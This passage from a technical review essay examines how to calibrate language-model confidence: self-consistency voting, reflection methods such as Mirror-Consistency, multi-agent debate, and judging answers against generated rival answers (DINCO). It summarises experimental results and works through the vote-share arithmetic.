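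Prompting may not be enough to make models good at this. Abbasloo and Cheng found that asking for self-reflection, voting over many samples and ordinary training for accuracy all failed to fix the surrender problem. They therefore trained the skill directly, using a method that seems to build on the idea behind Mirror-Consistency. The model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, decides whether the objection is valid and then gives a final answer. An automatic check against the known solution rewards correct answers and correct decisions about the objection. The training penalises giving up a right answer and rejecting a valid challenge equally, so that the model cannot do well by always yielding or never yielding.

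When eleven frontier models challenged them, the resulting models gave up correct answers less often than versions trained in the usual ways, by 25.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 for Gemma-2. The experiment measured accuracy after a challenge, not calibration. But it suggests that small models released well after GPT-3.5-turbo were weak at telling good objections from bad ones, a step Mirror-Consistency depends on.

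### Whether reflection repairs wrong answers

Reflection might also help by turning wrong majorities into right ones, but the cleanest evidence on whether models can do this unaided is discouraging. Mirzaei compared several methods with self-consistency (plain repeated sampling) at the same number of generated tokens, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder mathematics set. In three of the methods, the model inspected its own work. It criticised and rewrote an answer in Self-Refine, reflected and tried again in a forced version of Reflexion, and chose among eight samples in Best-of-N. These three methods scored below self-consistency in all 18 comparisons.

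Letting a model choose among its own samples became less harmful as models grew. Given the same eight samples, counting votes beat the model's own choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points at 7 billion, too little to distinguish from zero. Rewriting still hurt at 7 billion parameters, where Self-Refine trailed the equal-compute baseline by 3.6 and 6.3 points and forced Reflexion trailed it by 5.5 and 10.1.

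Unlike all three, Mirror-Consistency keeps the vote, so a bad reflection spoils some of the later samples but the majority still decides the answer. The most similar method in Mirzaei's study is debate, in which three copies of the model read one another's answers before voting. Debate trailed repeated sampling by 2.3 to 5.6 points in the four settings where Mirzaei ran it, and none of those gaps was significant after correction for multiple tests. This result is milder than the losses from rewriting, but there is still no sign that reading other answers repairs errors better than drawing more samples.

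Larger models seem to do better. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models with 20 billion to about a trillion parameters on AIME competition problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They compared sampling several independent attempts with letting each new attempt build on the earlier ones. With equal token budgets, the sequential method was more accurate in 43 of 45 configurations. The largest gain was for Qwen3-235B on the 2025 AIME problems, from 30.0% accuracy with six independent attempts to 76.7% with six sequential ones.

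This result is evidence that reconsidering can be a useful way to spend tokens, although parts of it should be read with caution. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points, and the comparison has no confidence intervals. Each attempt was also limited to 4,096 tokens. An independent attempt that reached the limit lost its work, whereas a sequential attempt could continue from where the previous one stopped. Some of the gain may therefore come from finishing long solutions rather than from reflecting on disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, most gains were below five points, though Qwen3-235B gained more than ten.

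Reflection can recover some correct minority answers. *PoTRE* (2026) examined tasks on which one of four agents had the right answer but lost the vote, and found that a synthesis step that read all the candidates recovered the right answer in 22% to 41% of cases. Majority voting scores zero on these tasks by definition, so the recovery rate does not count the correct majorities that the same step overturns.

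Reflection can also overturn correct majorities, which are usually much more common than correct minority answers. Suppose the majority is right on 80% of questions, and a correct answer loses the vote on another 5%. Recovering 30% of those losses adds 1.5 points of accuracy, but overturning just 2% of the correct majorities erases that gain. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports this trade-off. Models that saw a set of candidate answers usually followed the majority, but self-reflection made them do so much less, which lowered accuracy when most of the candidates were already correct.

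### Changed prompts and the content of dissent

A checklist might help even if its advice is poor, because it changes the prompt. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) observes that repeated samples from one model often reproduce the same errors. It divides the samples among different ways of solving the problem and reports substantial gains. Mirror-Consistency might get some of the same benefit by accident, since different disagreements produce different checklists and so different prompts.

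In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether the content of a disagreement matters by replacing it with something irrelevant. They used teams of ten copies of the same model, sampled at a temperature of 0.4, the same number of answers and temperature as Huang and colleagues used. After a first round of answers, the copies revised twice. In the debate condition, each copy read the reasoning of the other nine. In the noise condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer.

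On 1,017 questions from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with awkward numbers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.6% with a single unrevised answer. With revision, it scored 63.2% when given unrelated reasoning, 61.0% when given its own answer and 58.8% when given its peers' reasoning. Nearly all of the improvement came from answering repeatedly under a revised prompt, and relevant peer reasoning added nothing. The unrelated reasoning was coherent mathematics, however, and may have passed on some useful arithmetic habits, as Bertalanič and Fortuna note. Mirror-Consistency might produce a similar result with irrelevant checklists, and until this is tested, its accuracy gain is weak evidence that the model learned from dissent.

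There is also evidence that the content of the opposing argument matters. When Abbasloo and Cheng removed that content from their training, together with the rewards that depended on it, they lost between half and two-thirds of the improvement. But their model had been rewarded thousands of times for judging the content correctly, and a model that is only prompted has had no such practice.

### Votes that are no longer independent

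However well the checklists work, the vote share no longer estimates how often the model would repeat an answer to the same prompt, because earlier answers affect the prompts for later ones. If *qᵢ* is the probability that sample *i* gives a certain answer under the prompt it actually received, the expected vote share over *m* samples is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{vote share}] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i$$

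Suppose the model would answer 12 to the baker question 60% of the time, and a misleading checklist raises this to 85%. If six of ten samples use the checklist, the expected vote share is (4 × 0.60 + 6 × 0.85)/10 = 0.75. Drawing more samples does not bring it back to 0.60. A good checklist could raise the share of a correct answer by the same amount on another question, and the two scores would be indistinguishable.

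The vote share also becomes noisier from one run to the next. If any two of the *m* votes have a correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Ten votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7. For a vote share of 0.7, the standard error would be about 0.28 instead of 0.14. An early slip can shape a checklist and, through it, most of the later votes, so running the whole procedure again might give a very different share. The guarantees for independent samples described in the previous section, such as the bound on a vote returning the model's most likely answer, don't apply here.

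The confidence may still be well calibrated, but nine votes out of ten no longer mean that the model reached the same answer nine times independently.

Bertalanič and Fortuna provide data for measuring how far reading other answers can inflate agreement. They report the team's accuracy and its vote share, which is the average share of the team behind its leading answer. Vote share minus accuracy is the average overconfidence from using vote share as confidence, and ECE is at least the size of this gap. The table gives the gap in percentage points. MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult subjects, such as college physics and formal logic, from a multiple-choice test.

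| Benchmark and model | Peers' reasoning | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5 − 58.8 = 24.7 | 71.4 − 63.2 = 8.2 | 73.0 − 61.0 = 12.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 42.3 − 20.7 = 21.6 | 48.7 − 31.3 = 17.4 | 55.2 − 48.3 = 6.9 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.6 − 39.3 = 28.3 | 40.1 − 40.3 = −0.2 | 46.5 − 41.0 = 5.5 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 90.1 − 60.7 = 29.4 | 80.5 − 65.0 = 15.5 | 81.7 − 66.7 = 15.0 |
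| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 83.5 − 62.0 = 21.5 | 81.2 − 65.3 = 15.9 | 84.1 − 65.3 = 18.8 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 − 45.0 = 34.6 | 62.1 − 43.7 = 18.4 | 64.0 − 47.7 = 16.3 |

Reading peers' reasoning produced the largest gap between agreement and accuracy in all six cases. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this was mainly because agreement rose. For Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, agreement fell, but accuracy fell much further. Every result except the first row's is based on only 100 questions.

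Debate puts far more pressure on a model than Mirror-Consistency does, since each copy sees nine peers' answers instead of a checklist drawn from one comparison. It is uncertain how much the milder exposure helps. When Bertalanič and Fortuna cut the number of visible peers from nine to two, Qwen2.5-7B still adopted the previous round's most common answer 69.4% of the time on GSM-Hard, down from 73.4%. A checklist that doesn't state the majority answer might influence the model less, but that depends on how openly the model hints at the answer when writing the checklist.

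A model that generates answers in sequence can also settle early on a set of answers. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, studied methods that feed earlier answers or summaries of them back to the model. They call a set of answers an attractor if the method rarely leaves it. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of the runs entered an attractor within the first four steps. The method that combined several earlier answers at each step did so most often, at rates between 60.7% and 88.7%. At least 7.7% of the attractors were wrong even though another run of the same model on the same question had reached a correct one. Within a single such run, a stable answer can't be distinguished from a well-tested one.

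Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, show that repeated answers can be weak evidence of correctness when they are not at all independent. They interrupted a single reasoning path every 64 tokens to ask for its current answer. On MATH-500, the first answer to appear three times in a row was correct only 50.5% of the time, while the final answers from the same paths were correct 90.7% of the time. On one problem, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. Because every answer came from the same line of reasoning, agreement showed only that this reasoning had not yet changed. Mirror-Consistency falls between this case and self-consistency because each answer comes from a new path, but a checklist may have influenced that path.

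Either outcome is possible in theory. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate as a process in which each agent updates its beliefs based on its peers' answers, and proves that under certain conditions an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. Essentially all the benefit then comes from the vote, but confidence can still grow. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the correct one starts with 60% of the votes. If interaction moves that share to 20% or 100% with equal probability, its average remains 60%, but the winning answer's share rises from 60% to an average of 90%, and the correct answer now wins only half the time.

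This result depends on symmetry, meaning that an agent's belief equals the average belief of its neighbours. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the result with an analysis by Hu and colleagues, who prove that interaction can beat majority voting under other conditions. Mirror-Consistency is not symmetric, because it gives the model a majority answer and a dissenting one and asks it to find the error. If the model finds real errors more often than it invents them, reflection can add information the original votes lacked.

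## The case for judging an answer against its rivals

In Mirror-Consistency, reflecting on a disagreement changes the later samples and therefore the vote. A system can instead choose its answer first, then consider the competing answers only when estimating how likely that answer is to be correct. This procedure cannot correct a wrong answer, but since accuracy stays the same, any change in ECE must come from the confidence scores.

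### Contrary reasons in human judgment

Psychologists first tried this on people. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are overconfident because they rely on evidence for the answer they have chosen and neglect evidence against it. They gave 73 paid volunteers general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Each volunteer answered ten questions in the ordinary way and gave a probability of being right. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason for and against both options. The table gives the results for the 68 volunteers with usable data.

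| | Ordinary instructions | Reasons for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 0.629 | 0.669 |
| Average confidence | 0.720 | 0.697 |
| Overconfidence | 0.091 | 0.028 |
| Miscalibration term of the Brier score | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by 0.063, but 0.040 of that came from more correct answers and only 0.023 from lower confidence. The rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, so luck with the second set of questions may explain part of the improvement.

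In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer first and wrote their reasons afterwards, which is closer to judging a fixed answer. One group wrote a reason supporting its choice, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. The miscalibration term fell from 0.020 to 0.018 with supporting reasons, from 0.015 to 0.009 with contrary reasons, and from 0.012 to 0.006 with both. Only the change with contrary reasons was significant, and Koriat and colleagues were puzzled that asking for both had failed. But the term fell by 0.006 both in that group and in the group that wrote only contrary reasons, so the data give little evidence that a supporting reason cancels the benefit of a contrary one.

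People also found the task hard. Eleven of the 66 volunteers who had to argue against their own answer wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the main analysis left them out. (The improvement was still significant with them included.)

In the first experiment, confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen option, and at 0.00 with the strength of the first reason for the other option. Writing contrary reasons apparently made people less confident in general, but not especially where the contrary case was strongest. A general reduction in confidence improves the calibration of an overconfident person but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

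Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, applied a similar idea to social judgment. In two experiments with 150 participants, they had people consider the opposite possibility while weighing new evidence on social issues or testing an impression of someone's personality. They measured bias in these judgments, so the experiments support the broader idea that people neglect alternatives but don't bear directly on calibration.

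Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, suggest this work as a possible remedy for models, though they did not test it. The eleven models they studied stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on average but underconfident on some questions. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, they stated 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. If considering contrary reasons only lowered a model's confidence on every question, as it seems to have done in people, it would improve calibration in the one-year case and worsen it in the twenty-year case.

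### Showing a model its own samples

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested an early version for language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They asked a model whether an answer it had proposed was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "True" as the confidence. In a variant, the model first saw five of its own samples, labelled as brainstormed ideas. If the question was who the third president of the United States was, the list might contain James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model then judged one of these, such as Monroe.

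The largest model had 52 billion parameters, and none of the models in this test had been trained as an assistant. Showing the model the samples clearly improved its self-evaluation on arithmetic, trivia and predicting the last word of a passage. The gains were smaller on programming and on GSM8K, where each sample was a long solution. Without worked examples in the prompt, calibration was poor and the probability of "True" tended to stay near 50%. The prompt with twenty examples and the comparison samples produced the best Brier score.

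Part of the benefit may come from counting. Jefferson appears twice in the list and every other name once, so a model could raise its confidence in Jefferson without considering Monroe or Adams. Kadavath and colleagues noticed the resemblance to self-consistency. But they compared the list with a prompt that showed only one answer, which can't separate the effect of seeing rival answers from the effect of seeing how often each answer appears. Removing the duplicates from the list would have helped separate the two effects.

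A newer test with an assistant model was less encouraging. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* compares the true-or-false prompt with and without candidate answers, using LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct. On questions with one correct answer, the model was right 48.0% of the time. Adding the candidates made it more overconfident, raising its average confidence from 79.2% to 88.1%. AUROC rose from 0.729 to 0.760, but remained below the 0.802 achieved by the vote share. With confidence estimated by sampling true-or-false verdicts instead of reading the probability directly, adding the candidates lowered AUROC from 0.681 to 0.626.

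### Arguing for every candidate

A model that merely sees rival answers may not think about them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, made the model argue for each one. They held that models trust their own answers too much, and that a strong case for another answer should offset this. Their method has two steps:

1. For each possible answer, the model writes a justification of why it could be correct.
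2. The model reads all the justifications in one prompt and lists the most likely answers with a probability for each. The software repeats this step with the justifications in different orders and averages the probabilities given to the original answer.

Li and colleagues generated the original answer once at temperature zero and used it for every method, so differences in accuracy can't explain the results. They tested GPT-3.5 on the sentiment of reviews (IMDB and Flipkart), on whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and HANS), and on everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA and PIQA). The table compares the method with the vote share from samples with chain-of-thought reasoning, and with a similar list of answers and probabilities without justifications.

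| Dataset | ECE, vote share | ECE, list only | ECE, with justifications | AUROC, vote share | AUROC, list only | AUROC, with justifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.104 | 0.242 | 0.045 | 0.756 | 0.828 | 0.879 |
| Flipkart | 0.133 | 0.131 | 0.015 | 0.728 | 0.793 | 0.813 |
| SNLI | 0.043 | 0.089 | 0.157 | 0.667 | 0.636 | 0.779 |
| HANS | 0.152 | 0.273 | 0.022 | 0.594 | 0.533 | 0.699 |
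| CommonsenseQA | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0.009 | 0.818 | 0.694 | 0.835 |
| PIQA | 0.097 | 0.060 | 0.016 | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.834 |

With justifications, AUROC was highest on all six datasets and ECE was lowest on all but SNLI. On SNLI, the method separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the vote share did, but its probabilities were further from the actual accuracy.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the justifications with ordinary chains of thought that the model had written in answer to the question. AUROC fell on every dataset, from 0.879 to 0.724 on IMDB and from 0.699 to 0.537 on HANS. Arguing for each candidate therefore helped more than ordinary reasoning did.

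The order of the justifications mattered almost as much. Without shuffling and averaging, AUROC dropped to 0.759 on IMDB and 0.717 on Flipkart, both worse than the plain list. The order of the arguments can evidently sway a model's judgment, so a system that skipped the extra calls needed for shuffling might lose the whole benefit.

The advantage also varied with the model and the answer being judged. On CommonsenseQA, GLM-4 had an AUROC of 0.725 with justifications and 0.831 with the vote share. Li and colleagues repeated the GPT-3.5 test on the answer that self-consistency would return. The method then led the vote share by only 0.750 to 0.743 on CommonsenseQA, but by more on Flipkart and HANS.

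### Dividing by the confidence in rivals

Both methods so far show the model all the candidates together. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) argues for asking about each one separately. A model that sees the whole list can make its probabilities add up to 100% by arithmetic, whether or not it knows anything about the question. If it judges each answer in a separate prompt, its probabilities may add up to far more than 100%, which is a sign that it is overconfident.

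Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the example of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan's birth year. A model that knows nothing about the actor might give 60% confidence to "born in 1980" and, in a separate prompt, 60% to "born in 1990". The two claims can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 100%. They use the term "suggestibility" for a model's tendency to become more confident in a claim because it is in the prompt.

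Their method, DINCO (short for distractor-normalised coherence), corrects for it by assuming that suggestibility inflates confidence in all the answers to one question by about the same factor. If *s*(*a*) is the stated confidence in answer *a*, *t*(*a*) the confidence without the inflation, and *β* the factor, then *s*(*a*) = *β* *t*(*a*). Over a complete set of incompatible answers, the values of *t* must add up to 1, so

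$$\beta = \sum_a s(a)$$

and dividing each stated confidence by this total removes the inflation. For the two birth years, *β* is 1.2, and confidence in 1980 falls from 0.6 to 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

Real lists of rivals are neither complete nor free of repetition, so the full procedure takes more steps:

1. The model gives its main answer, *a*.
2. It generates rival answers, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin call distractors.
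3. In a separate prompt for each answer, the model judges whether that answer is correct.
4. A small language model trained to recognise entailment and contradiction compares the answers. Each rival *r* gets a uniqueness weight *u*, which is lower if other rivals imply it, and a contradiction weight *d*, which is near zero if the rival is compatible with the main answer.
5. The software divides the confidence in the main answer by the weighted total:

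$$\text{normalised confidence} = \frac{s(a)}{\max\Bigl(1,\; s(a) + \sum_r u_r\, d_r\, s(r)\Bigr)}$$

6. It averages the result with the vote share from ordinary samples.

Suppose the model also generates "the year 1990" as a rival and again gives it 60%. Without weights, the total would rise to 1.8 and confidence in 1980 would fall to 0.33, only because the same rival was counted twice. The uniqueness weight counts each form as a half, which keeps the total at 1.2 and the confidence at 0.5. A rival such as "the early 1980s" would get a contradiction weight near zero, since it may well describe the same year. If five samples had all answered 1980, the vote share would be 1, and the final confidence would be the average, (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

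The maximum in the denominator handles lists that contain no plausible rival. If the model gave 1990 only 10%, the total would be 0.7, and dividing by it would raise confidence in 1980 to 0.86, but the formula leaves it at 0.6. Division can therefore lower stated confidence but never raise it, so it can correct only overconfidence. It also fails to correct a firm misconception, because a model that gives 95% to a wrong year and almost nothing to any other keeps nearly all of its confidence.

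To test the idea behind the method, Wang and Stengel-Eskin added up the confidence that Qwen3-8B gave to ten answers for each of 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. As they expected, the total had a higher mean and median when the main answer was wrong, although many wrong answers had totals near zero. One question asked what a character in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. The model gave a confidence of 1.00 to its main answer, "a gun", but also to "a bomb" and "a stash of drugs", and 0.99 to "a jar of pickles". The weighted total was 5.91, which lowered the confidence in "a gun" to 0.17. That score reflected the model's ignorance, but it was too low for "a gun", since the reference answer was "a machine gun".

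The last step averages in the vote share because a model draws on its knowledge differently when it generates an answer than when it judges one. The answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of the same 1,000 questions.

### Results on trivia and short factual questions

Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave each method a budget of ten. DINCO used five samples and five rival answers, while vote share used ten samples. Vote share is the fraction of samples that match a separately generated main answer, which need not be the majority answer. Both methods score that main answer, so differences in accuracy don't affect the comparison. Small and medium open models answered TriviaQA, and two larger commercial models answered SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions.

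| Model | ECE, vote share | ECE, normalised confidence | ECE, DINCO | AUROC, vote share | AUROC, DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 | 0.780 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.713 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.129 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.741 | 0.863 |
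| GPT-4.1 (SimpleQA) | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (SimpleQA) | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.748 | 0.762 |

DINCO had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the vote share for all seven models, and better Brier scores. This is strong evidence that judging rivals can add information to a vote, because both calibration and discrimination improved while the answers stayed the same. Averaging did not help in every case. For Qwen3-1.7B, the normalised confidence alone had an ECE of 0.084, and averaging it with the overconfident vote share raised the ECE to 0.177. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the probability of the generated text did almost as well as DINCO, with an ECE of 0.098 and an AUROC of 0.773, and it needs no rivals or extra samples.

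Wang and Stengel-Eskin increased the number of samples for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA from 10 to 100, but the vote share hardly improved. It still did worse than DINCO, while using 7.6 times as much computation. Extra samples only measure more precisely how often the model repeats an answer. Asking the model about rival answers is a different kind of question, so it can reveal doubt that doesn't show up in the votes. DINCO used 32% more computation than a vote share with ten samples, or 10% more in a version that generates and judges each rival in one conversation.

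Normalising the stated confidence of Qwen3-8B improved its calibration only when rivals were weighted for overlap and contradiction. Normalisation lowered the ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 with the weights but raised it to 0.358 without them. Removing the weights also raised the ECE of DINCO from 0.097 to 0.130 and lowered its AUROC from 0.879 to 0.810. Without the weights, rivals that repeat one another or agree with the main answer inflate the total by which the stated confidence is divided, so the result is too low.

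All of these questions ask for a fact that the model either remembers or doesn't. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found similar gains on biomedical questions and on claims in generated biographies, but they did not test mathematics problems with long reasoning paths, the setting for most work on self-consistency. Asking a model whether 25 is the right distance between two bicycle stops might reveal very little if the model isn't allowed to calculate.

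### Rivals listed in one prompt

Asking for a list of guesses with probabilities needs only one call, so it takes much less compute than judging each rival in turn. In the same experiments, its results were mixed. Compared with stating a percentage for one answer, listing ten guesses lowered ECE from 0.226 to 0.146 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.311 to 0.254 for Gemma-3-4B, but raised it from 0.310 to 0.341 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.364 to 0.538 for Qwen3-1.7B. On SimpleQA, the list had an ECE of 0.338 with GPT-4.1 and 0.535 with Gemini-2.5-Flash, both far above the ECE of the vote share. Evidently, a model can list nine alternatives and still assign nearly all of the probability to its top answer.

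DINCO can also be used with commercial services that return only text, without the token probabilities that the usual version needs. For this black-box setting, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked the model for a list of candidate answers with probabilities, discarded the probabilities, and then asked for a percentage for each candidate in a separate prompt. With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, this version had a lower ECE than the vote share (0.161 against 0.220) but also a lower AUROC (0.605 against 0.750), and the Brier scores were nearly identical (0.251 against 0.252). Gemini-2.5-Flash showed the same trade-off, with a lower ECE (0.079 against 0.170) and a lower AUROC (0.697 against 0.748). The black-box version is therefore better for estimating roughly how often the system is right, but the vote share is better for picking out the answers worth checking.

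When asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, GPT-4.1 answered 2 with 100% confidence. In separate prompts, it also gave 100% to 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and 80% to 5 and 10. Dividing its confidence in 2 by the total for all ten answers reduced it to about 0.10, which is sensible for a model that is guessing. However, the correct answer, 3, would have received about the same score.

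Over the whole dataset, the normalised confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.607, and combining it with the vote share at half the weight lowered the combined AUROC to that level. The use of percentages probably doesn't fully explain this low score, because DINCO with percentages still reached AUROCs of 0.791 to 0.857 on TriviaQA. The harder SimpleQA questions or the use of rivals from a list could also explain it, but the experiments don't separate the two.

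### Generated rivals and minority answers

DINCO generates rival answers directly instead of taking them from the minority in a vote. For open models, the software uses beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers at once and returns a set of distinct complete ones. Wang and Stengel-Eskin chose this over repeated sampling because samples mostly reproduce the few most likely answers. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.95, all ten samples will match it about 60% of the time, leaving no minority answer to consider. A particular rival with probability 0.02 appears at least once in ten samples only 18% of the time. Beam search can still find that rival, and prompting for a list can produce answers the model would almost never give unprompted. *Think Twice Before Trusting* took its candidates from the fixed options of each task.

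A generated rival can therefore reveal doubt behind a unanimous vote, which methods that depend on dissenting votes cannot do. But it carries less evidence than a real minority answer. If three of ten votes are for 40, the model reaches 40 fairly often, and each vote comes with reasoning that can be checked for mistakes. Beam search returns 40 as a few tokens with a probability, and a prompted list returns it without a frequency. DINCO's judging prompts contain only the question and the short answer.

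Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results support weighing an answer against plausible alternatives. However, they did not test using only the minority answers from the samples as alternatives, so their results can't show how much of the benefit would remain under that restriction. Of the methods described here, the comparison samples of Kadavath and colleagues are the closest to real minority answers, but their effect can't be separated from the effect of vote counts.

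### When the rival is also correct

Every method in this section treats support for a rival as a reason for doubt, which makes sense only if the two answers can't both be correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* gives an example where they can. A model asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples, for a vote share of 0.9. When asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it answers acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times. The model is right in 18 of 20 samples on both questions, but on the second, acetaminophen has a vote share of only 0.3, and ibuprofen, the majority answer, has only 0.6.

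MACE, the benchmark built to study this, has 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers increased from one to six, the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its average vote share fell from 51.3% to 35.9%, so the vote share went from slightly overstating accuracy to greatly understating it. The vote share fell nearly three times as much as it did for the model with 8 billion parameters, probably because the larger model knows more of the correct answers and alternates between them, which makes its vote share a worse guide to accuracy.

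Asking the model for a list of guesses with probabilities did even worse. Its AUROC across the full mixture of questions was 0.484, below chance, because the model split its probability among several correct answers on the questions it was more likely to get right. When the model judged one answer as true or false, its average confidence was steadier, falling only from 79.2% to 75.4%, but it was too high throughout.

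The study's remedy is to add up the probabilities of the sampled responses instead of treating them as rivals. On the full mixture, this raised AUROC to 0.767, from 0.753 for the vote share, without a loss on questions with one answer. The gain is modest and concerns ranking rather than calibration. Adding up the probabilities also has a weakness in principle, because a model that alternates between a right answer and a wrong one could score as high as a model that alternates between two right ones.

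The 15 existing methods in the comparison did not include DINCO, whose contradiction weight could in theory solve the problem. If the small comparison model treated acetaminophen and ibuprofen as both acceptable, ibuprofen would get a weight near zero and confidence in acetaminophen would stay high. If it treated them as contradictory, two ratings of 0.9 would add up to 1.8, and confidence in a correct answer would fall to 0.5. The cello case gives some reason to expect the second outcome, because the comparison model gave "a bomb", "a set of keys" and "a stash of drugs" the full contradiction weight against "a gun", although one case could hold all four. Full weight is right for the distance between two bicycle stops, since 25 and 40 can't both be correct, but the headache question asked for *a* drug, so the system would have to allow for more than one correct answer.

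## The objection that shared errors leave no dissent

Every method described so far needs some sign of doubt: a dissenting vote, a challenge that makes the model change its answer, or a rival answer that the model also rates as plausible. A model with a firm misconception may show none of these. If all ten samples on the bicycle question end in 40, the vote share is 1, and Mirror-Consistency's reflection step never runs because there are no minority answers to consider. A wrong answer with a confidence of 1 also adds 1, the largest possible amount, to the sum behind the Brier score. The objection is that much of the worst overconfidence takes this form, so minority answers are missing where confidence most needs correcting.

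### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model's greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Larger models were therefore wrong less often, but a larger share of their errors had no dissenting samples.

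Tan and colleagues then tested whether confidence scores could detect the two kinds of error. Semantic entropy, which groups responses by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost from the definition, because a unanimous wrong answer gets the same score as a unanimous right one and is rated more confident than any right answer on which some responses differed.

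The probability of "True" doesn't depend on votes. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75, but stayed above chance in every test. Asking a model about its answer can therefore reveal some doubt even when the vote is unanimous, as the results for DINCO also suggested.

### How much overconfidence lies behind near-unanimous votes

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, an audit by Ding, measured how often a model's samples agree on a wrong answer. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, for 265,000 samples in all. Each participant's set of samples for one question counted as an entry. On GPQA-Diamond, the majority answer received at least 80% of the votes in 77% of the full-size model's entries, and it was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement entries (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%).

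Most of the model's miscalibration came from these entries, which had vote shares of at least 0.8. Across all entries, the vote share averaged 0.89, the majority answer was right 48% of the time, and the ECE was 0.41. Even if the entries below 0.8 averaged close to 0.8, the rest must have averaged at least about 0.92, but only 52% of them were correct. This gap accounts for about 0.3 of the ECE, or roughly three-quarters. Recalibration could lower the confidence of all these answers to about 52% without using any dissent, but it couldn't identify which ones were wrong.

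Self-consistency normally uses step-by-step reasoning, but the full-size model was not prompted for it. With GPT-4.1 mini, prompting for it lowered the error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28% and ECE from 0.30 to 0.22. The 48% figure may therefore overstate the problem for self-consistency in its usual form.

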